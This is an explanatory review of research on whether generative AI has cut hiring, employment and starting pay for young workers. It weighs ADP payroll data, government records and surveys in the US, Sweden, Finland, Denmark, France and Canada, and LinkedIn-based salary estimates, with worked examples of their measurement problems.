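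The evidence on assistance is weaker than the evidence on automation. In the first release of the data, the occupations with the highest assistance scores included registered nurses and maintenance workers, who do most of their work away from a computer. Young people's employment in these jobs may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI. Newer usage data gave a similar result for automation and again showed no clear link between assistance and young people's employment.

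### AI or education?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI". The gap kept growing after interest rates had peaked, which counts against interest rates as the explanation, but occupations exposed to AI had already begun to fall behind before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson told Fortune, "Whatever it is, it's not going away," which also left the cause open.

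The slump in technology hiring explains little of the gap in these data. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth differed by 19.3 points between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. The gap was 19.0 points when the researchers excluded computer occupations and 16.6 when they excluded technology firms. Adjusting for interest rates or remote work also changed it little.

Education made the most difference. For this test, the researchers mainly used a smaller set of firms with records since 2018. They grouped occupations by the share of workers with a college degree in 2017, then compared more and less exposed occupations with similar shares. The differences in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths, in percentage points, were:

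| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

For the youngest group, the adjustment cuts the gap from about 18 points to 9, with a margin of error running from a gap of roughly 20 points to a difference of 1 point in the opposite direction. Among the firms with records since 2021, the gap falls further, from 19 points to 6, and is no longer statistically significant.

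Suppose employment rises by 5 percent among young labourers but falls by 4 percent among young social workers and 13 percent among young accountants. Accountants are then 18 points behind labourers, but only 9 points behind social workers, who, like accountants, usually have degrees. The adjustment attributes half of the 18-point gap to education and leaves the 9-point gap between accountants and social workers.

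Whether the adjustment is right depends on why young social workers lost jobs. If the cause was unrelated to AI and affected all recent graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic, 9 points is the better estimate. But if AI reduced demand for graduates in general, because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and lectures, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and 18 points is closer to the truth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

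These explanations are hard to separate because education and exposure overlap so much. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so there are no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with the exposed ones.

Dividing the occupations by education gives some support to each side. In occupations where over 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and exposure to AI made little difference, which looks more like a problem for graduates in general than an effect of AI. But in occupations where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, young people's employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed ones, and education can't easily explain that difference.

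In the table, the adjustment hardly changes the results for people aged 26 to 40, so a general slump in graduate occupations wouldn't fit this pattern. The cause must have affected the youngest graduates in particular. Either disrupted schooling or AI that replaces mainly beginners' work would do that.

The researchers also had an AI model rate how much each job relies on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks or written procedures, and on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely more on codified knowledge, as we would expect if AI replaces that knowledge. But this link was no longer significant after an adjustment for education, so the result doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

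### Payroll data are selective too

ADP's sample has very few firms with fewer than ten employees. It overrepresents manufacturing and wholesale trade and underrepresents shops, hotels and restaurants.

ADP's payroll sample also has too many jobs that are exposed to AI. In 2022, 66 percent of the women aged 22 to 25 in the sample and 51 percent of the men worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, the shares were 41 and 34 percent. The same percentage fall in exposed jobs therefore reduces young people's total employment more in ADP's data than nationally.

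The fixed set of firms excludes any that closed, left ADP or opened after January 2021. Total employment at the remaining firms grew by 6.3 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with an official figure of 3.1 percent. When the researchers included all of ADP's clients, total employment fell by 3.7 percent, but the gap between more and less exposed young workers was similar. Neither sample shows much about small start-ups, some of which may be hiring the graduates that larger firms no longer want.

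Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of workers. The researchers fill a gap with the same person's previous occupation if there is one, and otherwise with the next one recorded. They conclude that this choice doesn't drive their results, but it does affect their size:

| Treatment of missing occupations | Change in employment at ages 22 to 25, most exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| Drop the worker | −8% |
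| Use the previous occupation | −7% |
| Use the previous or the next occupation | −12% |

Filling in a missing job title from the worker's next record may exaggerate the decline. Someone with no title in November 2022 can get one from a 2023 record, but someone hired without a title in June 2026, the last month of data, has no later record. The method would add workers at the start of the period but not at the end. If it affected all occupations equally, the measured decline in exposed jobs would be too large, but the gap between exposed and least exposed jobs would be about right. The least exposed occupations grew under all three methods.

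### Comparison with the American Community Survey

The American Community Survey samples the whole population and is much larger than the monthly household survey. The latest results available to Brynjolfsson and colleagues were for 2024, so they compared it with ADP's payroll data from 2022 to 2024. In ADP's data, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the American Community Survey, the difference was only 2 points and could have been zero.

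Limiting the survey to full-time employees, to match ADP's sample, made almost no difference. The two sources agree in one part of the economy and disagree in most of the rest:

| Sector | Share of young workers, survey | Share of young workers, ADP | Gap in points, survey | Gap in points, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | 22% | 34% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 21% | 18% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
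| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −1.5 | −8.0 |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | 20% | 23% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| *All sectors* | | | −1.9 | −13.2 |

In professional services, information and finance, young workers in exposed occupations fell far behind in both sources. This is the best support for the ADP result because these sectors have many of the office jobs in which people use AI most. However, the survey's estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from −35 to −7 points.

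ADP has a larger share of its young workers in these sectors than the survey does, but that explains little of the overall disagreement. Matching ADP's sector shares to the survey's would shrink its gap by only about 2 points.

The survey and ADP's payroll records differ most in education, health and public administration. In the survey, young people's employment in this sector rose by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations and fell by 12 percent in the least exposed. In ADP's records, it grew in both groups, slightly more in the least exposed. One reason could be that ADP's sample includes few government employers.

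Part of the disagreement may also come from the survey. The Census Bureau weights respondents so that the results match the whole population. In 2024 it changed how it estimates immigration, which affected these weights. It advises researchers to compare percentages between years instead of totals, but the ADP study measures changes in totals. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights, the survey's gap in education, health and public administration fell from +24.5 to +11.2 points. Across all sectors, the gap among full-time employees widened from about −2 to −4 points, still 9 points from the ADP figure.

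Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap appears specific to the ADP sample, and warn against applying it to the whole economy. They are particularly concerned that young people may have moved to firms outside the sample. If a large bank that uses ADP hires 20 fewer graduates and small firms that don't use ADP hire 15 of them for similar work, the payroll data show 20 lost jobs, although only five of those graduates are out of work.

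## Do government records and surveys confirm the payroll result?

Government records confirm the direction of the payroll result but not its size. In both the United States and Sweden, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in work exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. But no official source shows a gap of 19 percent across the economy, and studies in Finland and Denmark found little or no effect.

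### US employers' records, by industry

The broadest US evidence comes from the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, official statistics on hires, departures and employment that cover nearly all formal jobs. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used them to track workers aged 22 to 24, grouped by industry and state. In the 20 percent of these groups most exposed to AI, hiring of these workers dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out. Over the next ten quarters, to about mid-2025, their employment fell by 12 percent after statistical adjustment, while employment in less exposed industries remained stable. Higher exposure was associated with fewer young workers in most sectors, so a slump at technology companies can't be the whole explanation.

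These records also count young people who moved to firms outside the ADP sample, so the 12 percent fall makes it less likely that the ADP result comes only from the kind of firm that uses ADP.

However, the records don't include occupations, so Tucker had to score whole industries. Suppose a software company employs 60 young programmers and 40 young people in less exposed jobs, such as catering and maintenance. If AI reduces the number of programmers by 20 percent, the company has 88 young workers left. If it instead loses customers and cuts the number of young workers in every job by 12 percent, it also has 88. Payroll data with occupations would distinguish the two cases, but industry data can't.

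Industry data can also miss real losses. If a hospital stops hiring junior bookkeepers, the lost exposed jobs are counted in an industry with fairly low exposure, which makes the gap between industries look smaller. The 12 percent and ADP's 19 percent therefore measure different things, and we can't treat one as a correction of the other.

By early 2025, the hiring rate of young workers in exposed industries had largely recovered, mainly because the rate is hires divided by employment and employment had shrunk. For example, if an industry has 100 young workers and hires 30 in a quarter, its rate is 30 percent. If it later has 88 young workers and hires 26, its rate is again almost 30 percent, even though it hires four fewer people and still has 12 fewer young workers.

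Tucker also compared young workers with older ones in the same industries. Hiring to replace leavers and the number of jobs added both dropped abruptly for young workers, relative to older ones, when ChatGPT was released. But some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. Exposed industries weren't unusually sensitive to unexpected interest rate changes in general, but Tucker estimates that such changes could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025. If that share applies to the 12 percent, it is about 3 points, which leaves 9 for AI and every other cause.

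Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) are trying another way to measure exposure in *Graduating Into Disruption*. They score each college major by the occupations its recent graduates used to enter, then examine how those occupations change after generative AI becomes common. The advantage is that a graduate's score doesn't depend on finding a job. An accounting graduate who works in a café still counts as exposed.

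### Unemployment claims in California

Unemployment benefit claims do record occupation, because applicants choose their previous job from a menu. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) sorted the state's claims up to May 2026 by the occupation's exposure to AI. They found no statewide surge in claims from the most exposed quarter of occupations. These occupations accounted for 27.8 percent of claims in 2017 to 2019 and 30.3 percent in 2023 to 2025, an increase that was not statistically significant.

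Unemployment claims have not surged since then either. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), which updates the study every month, shows a seasonally adjusted three-month average of about 49,800 claims a month from highly exposed occupations in October, down 1.3 percent from September.

Among people with a bachelor's degree, monthly claims from highly exposed occupations did rise, from about 13,000 in November 2022 to over 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims tend to peak in summer, so some of the rise to July 2023 was seasonal. But claims in 2025 and 2026 were also above their levels in the years before the pandemic, which is more convincing evidence of an increase.

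In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from exposed occupations rose by more than 50 percent after ChatGPT's release and stayed high relative to the rest of the state. But the average exposure of Bay Area claims had started rising several months before the release, when technology companies were beginning to reverse their pandemic hiring. Hyman and colleagues think the end of the hiring boom explains the first rise in 2023 better than it explains why claims were still high three years later.

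They also used a difference-in-differences model to estimate the gap between exposed and other claims, but their technical appendix gives no margin of error. The model has only two numbers for each month, one for each group, and fits both exactly, so there is no unexplained variation from which to estimate how much chance contributed.

The claims data can't test the payroll result for young workers. The tracker's charts leave out people aged 16 to 25 because the data include too few of them. Many haven't worked long enough or earned enough to qualify for unemployment benefits, and graduates who were never hired can't claim them.

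To check whether unemployment claims respond to AI layoffs, Hyman and colleagues looked at six large employers that announced "AI-driven" job cuts between March 2024 and April 2025. Claims from their staff jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially from occupations exposed to AI, and about 58 percent of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. A wave of mass layoffs in exposed jobs would therefore appear in the data. The researchers relied partly on the companies' own explanations for the cuts, so the result doesn't establish that AI caused them.

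Hyman and colleagues conclude that layoffs, as well as slower hiring, have reduced employment in exposed jobs. But in ADP's data, young people's departures didn't rise. Both findings could be correct, because the extra unemployment claims came from graduates of all ages and were most noticeable in the Bay Area and the technology sector.

### Why household surveys can't settle it

The government's monthly household survey would be ideal for this question if it were larger, but it includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month.

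Suppose the survey includes 36 young developers in one month. If their true number then fell by 19 percent, we would expect the survey to find about 29, a drop of 7. But the difference between two samples this small typically varies by about 8 through chance alone (its standard error). The survey could easily show no fall, or one twice as large.

Combining twelve months of interviews covers only about 3.4 times as many households as a single month, because the survey interviews each household for four months, leaves it alone for eight, then interviews it for four more. That gives roughly 122 different young developers before the decline and 99 after it, a drop of 23 with a standard error of about 15. Researchers normally want a result to be about twice its standard error before they rule out chance, and this drop is only about one and a half times its standard error. Comparing developers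 with another small occupation would add more error.

Combining all exposed occupations gives larger samples, but the results for young people are still uncertain. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a report from Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) scored occupations by what AI can do and what people use Claude for, giving more weight to automation. They found no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in them fell by about half a percentage point after ChatGPT's release, a relative decline of 14 percent.

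This agrees with ADP's finding that hiring fell, but Massenkoff and McCrory describe the 14 percent figure as barely statistically significant. They also list other explanations. More young people may have stayed in their jobs or switched to other careers, and the survey may have recorded some job changes wrongly.

Unemployment figures for people of all ages show no sign of an effect from AI. According to SIEPR, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, uses the household survey to track which jobs unemployed people used to have. If AI were causing many layoffs, a growing share of unemployed people should come from exposed occupations, but the Lab found no significant trend of this kind.

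These tests detect layoffs better than they detect a shortage of first jobs. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't in any occupation. If accounting firms hired 100 fewer graduates and all 100 stayed unemployed, the unemployment rate of accountants wouldn't change. Those who had worked in a café as students would raise the rate for café workers, a less exposed occupation, which would make AI look less harmful.

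The unemployment rate of recent graduates avoids this problem because it includes them regardless of their previous job. It reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. That increase is about twice the rise in either group of occupations, but the rate can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that has made it harder for graduates to find work.

The household survey is more useful for larger groups, such as programmers of all ages. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) found that employment in occupations with a lot of programming is still growing, but much more slowly than before ChatGPT. According to the website AI as Normal Technology, growth is about 3 percentage points a year below an estimate of growth without AI. Over three years, that adds up to about 9 percent fewer coders than there would otherwise have been. Coders make up about 3.7 percent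 of US workers, so the shortfall is about 0.3 percent of all jobs, too little to stand out in the national total.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from the same study that about a third of coders work in IT services. A slump in that industry alone could therefore look like a problem with programming. Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve adjusted for slowdowns in the industries that employ coders and found that these didn't explain the change, so something seems to have affected the occupation itself.

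AI is the obvious explanation, but companies in many industries may also have hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and adjusting for industry wouldn't remove that effect. The result supports the idea that demand for programming has weakened, but because it covers programmers of every age, it doesn't show whether beginners have suffered more than experienced ones.

### Sweden and Finland

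Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal data as frequent records of everyone in work, with ages and occupations. Sweden's records come close to this. Employers there tell the tax authority every month who is on their payroll, and population registers add each person's age, sex and occupation. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues used these records to compare jobs at the same employer that differ in their exposure to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release.

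By the first half of 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations, with an uncertainty range of 4.9 to 5.8 percent. Workers aged 31 to 49 were essentially unaffected. The fall came almost entirely from reduced hiring, and the change in departures was about a quarter as large as the change in hiring.

Labour law probably isn't the main reason that Swedish employers cut hiring instead of laying people off. Lodefalk and colleagues point out that Sweden's last-in, first-out rule constrains dismissals, which could explain the choice. But the rule gives the least protection to recent recruits, who must be dismissed first, and US employers also cut hiring without any such rule.

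The Swedish effect looks far smaller than the American one, but much of the difference comes from what the researchers compared:

| Source | Age | Comparison | Latest data | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, all firms together | 22–25 | Two most exposed fifths of occupations and the rest | June 2026 | −19% |
| ADP, within firms | 22–25 | Most and least exposed fifths of occupations | June 2026 | About −5% (not significant) |
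| Tucker | 22–24 | Most exposed fifth of industry and state groups and the rest | Mid-2025 | About −12% |
| Lodefalk and colleagues | 22–25 | Most exposed and less exposed occupations, within employers | First half of 2025 | −5.5% |

The Swedish result is close to the within-firm estimate from ADP, which also leaves out the effect of whole companies shrinking. The Swedish estimate is much more precise because it covers the entire workforce. It is therefore good evidence that young people's relative employment in exposed jobs fell even at firms that weren't shrinking overall, but it isn't evidence that the gap was 19 percent.

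Lodefalk and colleagues also report that employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 1.6 percent for young women and 0.7 percent for young men. These figures must come from a different comparison than the 5.5 percent, because the overall fall can't be larger than both the women's and the men's. About two-fifths of the gap between women and men arose because young women more often work in the most exposed jobs, such as payroll administration, where 82 percent of staff are women. The rest of the gap is less certain, because less exposed jobs for young men were also shrinking, which makes the men's relative decline look smaller.

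Kauhanen and Rouvinen found no comparable decline in Finland, although they also used whole-population records and a similar method. To find out why, Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted the Swedish data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and used the Finnish study's exposure score, but the Swedish decline barely changed.

Data and method are therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, which probably reflects real differences between the countries. Finnish employers may have adopted AI less intensively, or vocational training may lead more young Finns into jobs that AI can't do. Nobody has tested which of these matters. The contrast weakens the case that AI alone explains the fall in Sweden, because young Finns had access to the same chatbots.

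### Denmark, France and Canada

The Danish study *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used surveys to measure AI use directly, instead of relying on exposure scores, and combined them with government records on workers and firms. According to SIEPR's summary, AI has changed people's tasks and how they spend their time, but has so far had no effect on employment, hours or earnings. Hyman and colleagues report that firms that adopted AI didn't significantly change their employment patterns either.

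This is good evidence against large effects on people who already have jobs, but weaker evidence about beginners. A survey of workers can't include graduates whom firms decided not to hire, and those decisions needn't affect the pay or hours of existing staff. A firm's total employment isn't a sensitive test either. If 8 percent of its staff are aged 22 to 25 and their number falls by a tenth, its workforce shrinks by only 0.8 percent.

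Employment protection probably doesn't explain the Danish result, since employers in Denmark can dismiss staff fairly easily. The studies' methods probably better explain why the Swedish result is different. The Danish study compares people and firms that use AI with those that don't, while the Swedish study compares more and less exposed occupations for one age group. An employer that stopped recruiting juniors because it expected to use AI later would contribute to the Swedish decline, but the Danish study could count it as a firm without AI.

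The French evidence is closer to the Swedish. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no clear fall in total headcount.

One reason could be that firms are replacing some permanent contracts with fixed-term ones. Suppose a company normally hires 20 young people on permanent contracts and 10 on fixed-term ones. If it is unsure how much work AI will take over, it might hire 14 on permanent contracts and 16 on fixed-term ones instead. Its permanent hiring would fall by 30 percent, but it would still hire 30 people. French law gives employers a reason to do this, because letting a fixed-term contract expire is easier than dismissing a permanent employee. Headcount could also stay steady because fewer people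 leave, or because young recruits are too small a part of the workforce to affect the total. In either of those cases, some young people would have lost the chance of a job, whereas a shift to fixed-term contracts would leave them with less job security.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to the November 2026 Head Topics article *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests the Canadian job market has weakened for young people generally, but it doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI. For example, if hiring fell by 20 percent in exposed jobs and 15 percent in others, the weak market would explain most of the decline in exposed jobs, but AI could still account for the other 5 points.

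## Has pay for junior workers fallen?

The evidence is mixed. Pay estimated from LinkedIn profiles has fallen for new junior jobs exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs. But ADP's payroll records show no clear link between AI exposure and young recruits' starting pay. The payroll records are better evidence because they contain what firms actually paid, although they cover only base pay.

### Lower estimated pay in exposed jobs

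The largest study of junior pay exists in two versions with different titles and methods. In the first, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025) used Revelio Labs' data on about 450 million positions held by 138 million US workers. They scored each firm by the AI exposure of its jobs in October 2022, then compared the least exposed fifth of firms with the rest.

For the second, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, compared occupations within the same firm and year, such as programmers and security guards at one bank. This version has data to June 2026 but covers only service industries such as information, finance and professional services. Its figures compare jobs near the top of the exposure range (the 90th percentile) with jobs near the bottom (the 10th). Changes in estimated starting pay, after inflation, were:

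| | 2025 version | 2026 version, average since 2023 | 2026 version, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | −6.3% | −4.2% | −7.5% |
| Mid-level | −5.9% | −2.5% | −3.2% |
| Senior | Stable or higher | −1.8% (not significant) | −1.8% (not significant) |
| All levels | −4.5% | −5.8% | −10.8% |

These are all relative changes. If pay rises by 8 percent at the least exposed firms and 2 percent at the others, pay at the others falls by 5.6 percent in relative terms, even though it has risen. This matters most for the 2025 version, in which pay in the least exposed group started growing faster after ChatGPT's release. The 2026 version is more convincing because anything that changes pay across a whole firm cancels out.

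The 10.8 percent fall for all levels in 2026 is larger than the fall at any single level. This could happen if exposed occupations also shifted towards lower-paid levels, but the 2025 version found a smaller junior share of new positions at exposed firms. The analyses by level also use somewhat different sets of jobs, which may explain part of the difference. The 7.5 percent figure is therefore a better guide to junior pay than the 10.8 percent figure.

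Junior pay fell in every age group, and most among people over 40. In the ADP employment data, by contrast, only the youngest workers fell far behind. The fall in pay for all levels was concentrated in large firms, and it shrank by more than half when Azar and colleagues gave every combination of firm, occupation and city equal weight.

### How Revelio Labs estimates a salary

LinkedIn profiles don't normally state pay, so Revelio Labs predicts it from the job title, seniority, company, location, year and how long the person has worked at the company. It trained its model on salaries from visa applications, job ads and people who reported their own pay. If Revelio has no salaries for a company, it uses salaries from the companies that workers join from and leave for. For example, it could estimate what Apple pays software engineers from salaries at other technology companies.

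Job ads have often lacked pay data. *Burning Glass Salary Model* (2021) reports that only about 15 percent of the ads collected by Burning Glass, now part of Lightcast, had usable salary information. The set of ads that state pay has also changed. In January 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release, California and Washington State, for example, began requiring many employers to include pay in their ads.

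Revelio's salary model doesn't directly use a person's education or skills. If two graduates join the same firm in the same city with the same title and seniority, they get the same salary estimate, even if one negotiated $10,000 more. *Human Capital in Context* (2026), a study of how well workers and firms match, uses Revelio's salaries only to check its results, because the salaries are "modeled rather than observed".

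In the 2026 version of the pay study, new recruits who listed generative AI skills had estimated starting pay 8 to 9 percent higher than others in the same kind of job at the same firm. Since the model doesn't directly use skills, this premium probably reflects the recruits' titles or seniority. It doesn't show that employers pay more for the skills themselves.

### When the estimate falls but pay doesn't

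Suppose employers in a city pay new junior analysts $60,000 and state that figure in their ads. The next year they advertise a range of $50,000 to $62,000 but still pay $60,000. If the model uses the middle of the range, its estimate drops almost 7 percent, to $56,000. If a firm renames its junior analysts "data assistants", and other firms pay data assistants $54,000, the estimate could fall by 10 percent even though the analysts' pay hasn't changed.

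New titles can even lower average pay at two levels at once. Suppose 50 new junior jobs pay $50,000 on average and 30 new mid-level jobs pay $75,000. Employers then give mid-level titles to four of the better-paid junior jobs, which pay $65,000 before and after:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average junior pay | $50,000 | $48,700 | −2.6% |
| Average mid-level pay | $75,000 | $73,800 | −1.6% |

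The 2025 version found a shift of roughly this size. By 2024, the junior share of new positions at exposed firms had fallen by 4 percent, and the mid-level share had risen by about as much. Relabelling could therefore explain part of the 6 percent falls in junior and mid-level pay, but probably not most of either fall.

Changes in ads or titles distort the comparison only if they are more common in jobs exposed to AI. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether they are.

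### Checks against actual pay

Azar and colleagues compared Revelio's pay estimates with official average pay for each combination of occupation and industry and found a correlation of 0.81. They also cite a correlation of 0.89 between estimates based on Revelio's data and pay by occupation in the American Community Survey.

Both figures show that the estimates distinguish well-paid occupations from badly paid ones, but they don't show that the estimates track changes in pay over time. Suppose lawyers earn $130,000, accountants $80,000 and clerks $42,000. If the model lowers its estimate for clerks to $39,000 the next year although they still earn $42,000, the correlation hardly changes, but the data show a false pay cut of 7 percent.

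Azar and colleagues ran a better check by repeating the analysis with pay stated in job ads, which doesn't depend on Revelio's model. They found a fall of 8.7 percent by 2026, so the model is unlikely to have created the whole decline. But the figure covers jobs at all levels of seniority, and employers may pay something different from what they advertise.

Official pay statistics also show a decline. In the same service industries, median hourly pay in the most exposed occupations was 6.7 percent lower in 2024 and 4.9 percent lower in 2025, relative to the least exposed. These figures cover existing staff as well as new recruits, so we expect them to change more slowly than starting pay. However, without an adjustment that makes the more and less exposed jobs more comparable, the average decline is only about a quarter as large, though still statistically significant.

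In the 2025 version, Azar and colleagues also found similar declines in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. Neither official source separates junior jobs from senior ones, so the 7.5 percent fall in junior pay has still not been checked against what juniors earned.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* looks more directly at beginners, using about 1.3 million graduates' first jobs. Graduates who entered occupations more exposed to AI used to earn more than otherwise similar graduates. This premium was about 70 percent smaller for jobs that started in December 2022 or later.

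The salaries again come from Revelio's model, and the researchers couldn't check them against actual pay, so this isn't independent confirmation. The study also doesn't compare graduates within the same firm. If fewer young programmers get into the best-paying software companies and more join smaller ones, the premium shrinks even if every company pays the same as before.

### Base pay in payroll records

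ADP's payroll records include each worker's annual base pay. After adjusting it for inflation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay trends by age or exposure to AI. Pay showed no obvious relationship with exposure among young people starting a new job, but rose slightly faster in exposed jobs among older recruits. People of all ages who stayed at the same firm had slower pay growth in more exposed jobs.

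Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these pay differences small compared with the employment gap of about 20 percentage points, but a 5 percent pay gap would also be small by that standard. The result for young recruits is stronger evidence against a fall in junior pay because it compares starting pay directly.

The two sources also cover different groups. ADP's sample includes all industries, while Azar and colleagues found significant falls only in information, finance and professional services. If a third of young workers had jobs in these sectors, and their pay fell by 7.5 percent while nobody else's changed, average pay for young workers would fall by only about 2.5 percent, which is harder to detect. The fall among exposed workers would be somewhat larger, because many of them work in these sectors.

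Base pay also leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares. Suppose a junior banker earns a salary of $90,000 and a bonus of $30,000. If the bank cuts the bonus to $18,000, total pay falls by 10 percent, but base pay stays the same. These extras are largest in well-paid jobs, many of which are highly exposed to AI. But this limitation can't explain the whole disagreement with Revelio's data, because Revelio Labs estimates base salary separately from total compensation, and job ads often state only base pay.

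Other research has also found no fall in pay. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* cites newer Danish data in which nearly everyone used chatbots at workplaces that supported their use, but earnings didn't measurably change. Chatbot users and non-users did earn different amounts, but those differences predated ChatGPT. The paper also cites a US survey that found small pay gains where people used AI more. Neither result is specifically about junior workers.

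### How fewer hires can raise average pay

When a firm hires fewer juniors, the average pay of its young staff can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a firm has four new recruits on $50,000 and six more experienced young employees on $60,000, for an average of $56,000. A year later, pay at each level is the same and the firm again has six experienced young employees, but it has only one new recruit, so the average is about $58,600. Even if the firm had cut the new recruit's pay to $45,000, the average would still have risen, to about $57,900.

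Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at new recruits separately from people who stayed. But the mix of recruits can change too. Suppose a firm used to hire two outstanding graduates at $60,000 each and three others at $50,000, an average of $54,000. It now hires only two outstanding graduates, at $57,000 each. Average starting pay has risen by almost 6 percent, although the firm pays outstanding graduates 5 percent less than before. ADP's finding that young recruits' pay hasn't fallen could therefore hide a pay cut if firms have become choosier.

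Something like this may have happened in software. After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the difference later narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have mainly stopped hiring lower-paid engineers. Alternatively, fewer young engineers may have been available, which would push up their pay and reduce hiring.

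A change in who firms hire could also make pay seem to fall. In the 2025 version of their study, Azar and colleagues found that new junior and mid-level recruits at exposed firms had become less educated on average. If these recruits took lower-paid jobs than earlier recruits did, average starting pay would drop even if the pay for each job stayed the same.

In the 2026 version, the researchers adjusted for recruits' gender, race, education and experience, which reduced the estimated fall in pay by only about 6 percent. This is some evidence that a change in the mix of recruits explains little of the fall. The evidence is limited because Revelio gives a graduate and a non-graduate with the same title, seniority and firm the same estimated salary, so adjusting for education can't show much about what employers pay for it.

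### Why pay may fall later than hiring

Employers can stop recruiting quickly, but they rarely cut the base pay of existing staff. Letting inflation reduce its value is easier. If a graduate salary stays at $60,000 while prices rise by 3 percent a year, it loses almost 6 percent of its value in two years. A firm that needs fewer juniors may therefore cut hiring first, with pay falling behind inflation only later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this kind of delay may be one reason pay has changed little so far.

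Pay may also grow more slowly because people change jobs less often. In the profile data, Azar and colleagues found that the share of workers moving directly to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points more in highly exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones, a difference equal to 29 percent of the average rate before ChatGPT. The relative decline had already begun in 2023, so delays in updating profiles can't explain all of it. The share of workers who left a job and remained without one didn't clearly rise.

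People often get a raise by moving to another employer, or by threatening to. A junior worker without other offers could start on the same salary as earlier recruits but earn less than they did a few years into the job. ADP's records show slower pay growth among people who stayed in AI-exposed jobs, which is consistent with this, but the slowdown affected older workers as well.

AI could also push pay up in some jobs and down in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that the effect depends on which tasks a technology takes over. If AI does a junior accountant's data entry and leaves the difficult judgements, fewer people can do the remaining job, so it may pay more even though firms hire fewer accountants. Pay is likely to fall if AI instead makes the difficult judgements, because more people can do the data entry that remains. Average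 pay across all exposed occupations could therefore change little even if AI had changed pay in many of them.

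## Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Part of the decline began before ChatGPT came out. US employers began cutting ads for jobs exposed to AI in spring 2022, more than six months earlier. But young people's employment in exposed jobs has since fallen well below its pre-pandemic level, relative to other jobs. Neither higher interest rates nor the end of the pandemic hiring boom clearly explains that later fall.

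### Interest rates rose first

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) compared the timing of US interest rate rises with trends in 238 million US job ads collected by Lightcast. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, ads peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

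Iscenko and Curto Millet both work for Google, which sells AI products and has an interest in AI not being blamed for job losses. But Liberty Street Economics, using Lightcast ads and a different exposure score, also found that exposed occupations were falling behind before ChatGPT.

Junior and senior ads in the occupations most exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and junior ads levelled off sooner. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior ads should have fallen further than senior ads. However, the number of ads would not change if a firm still posted a single ad but hired fewer graduates through it.

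### Why a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

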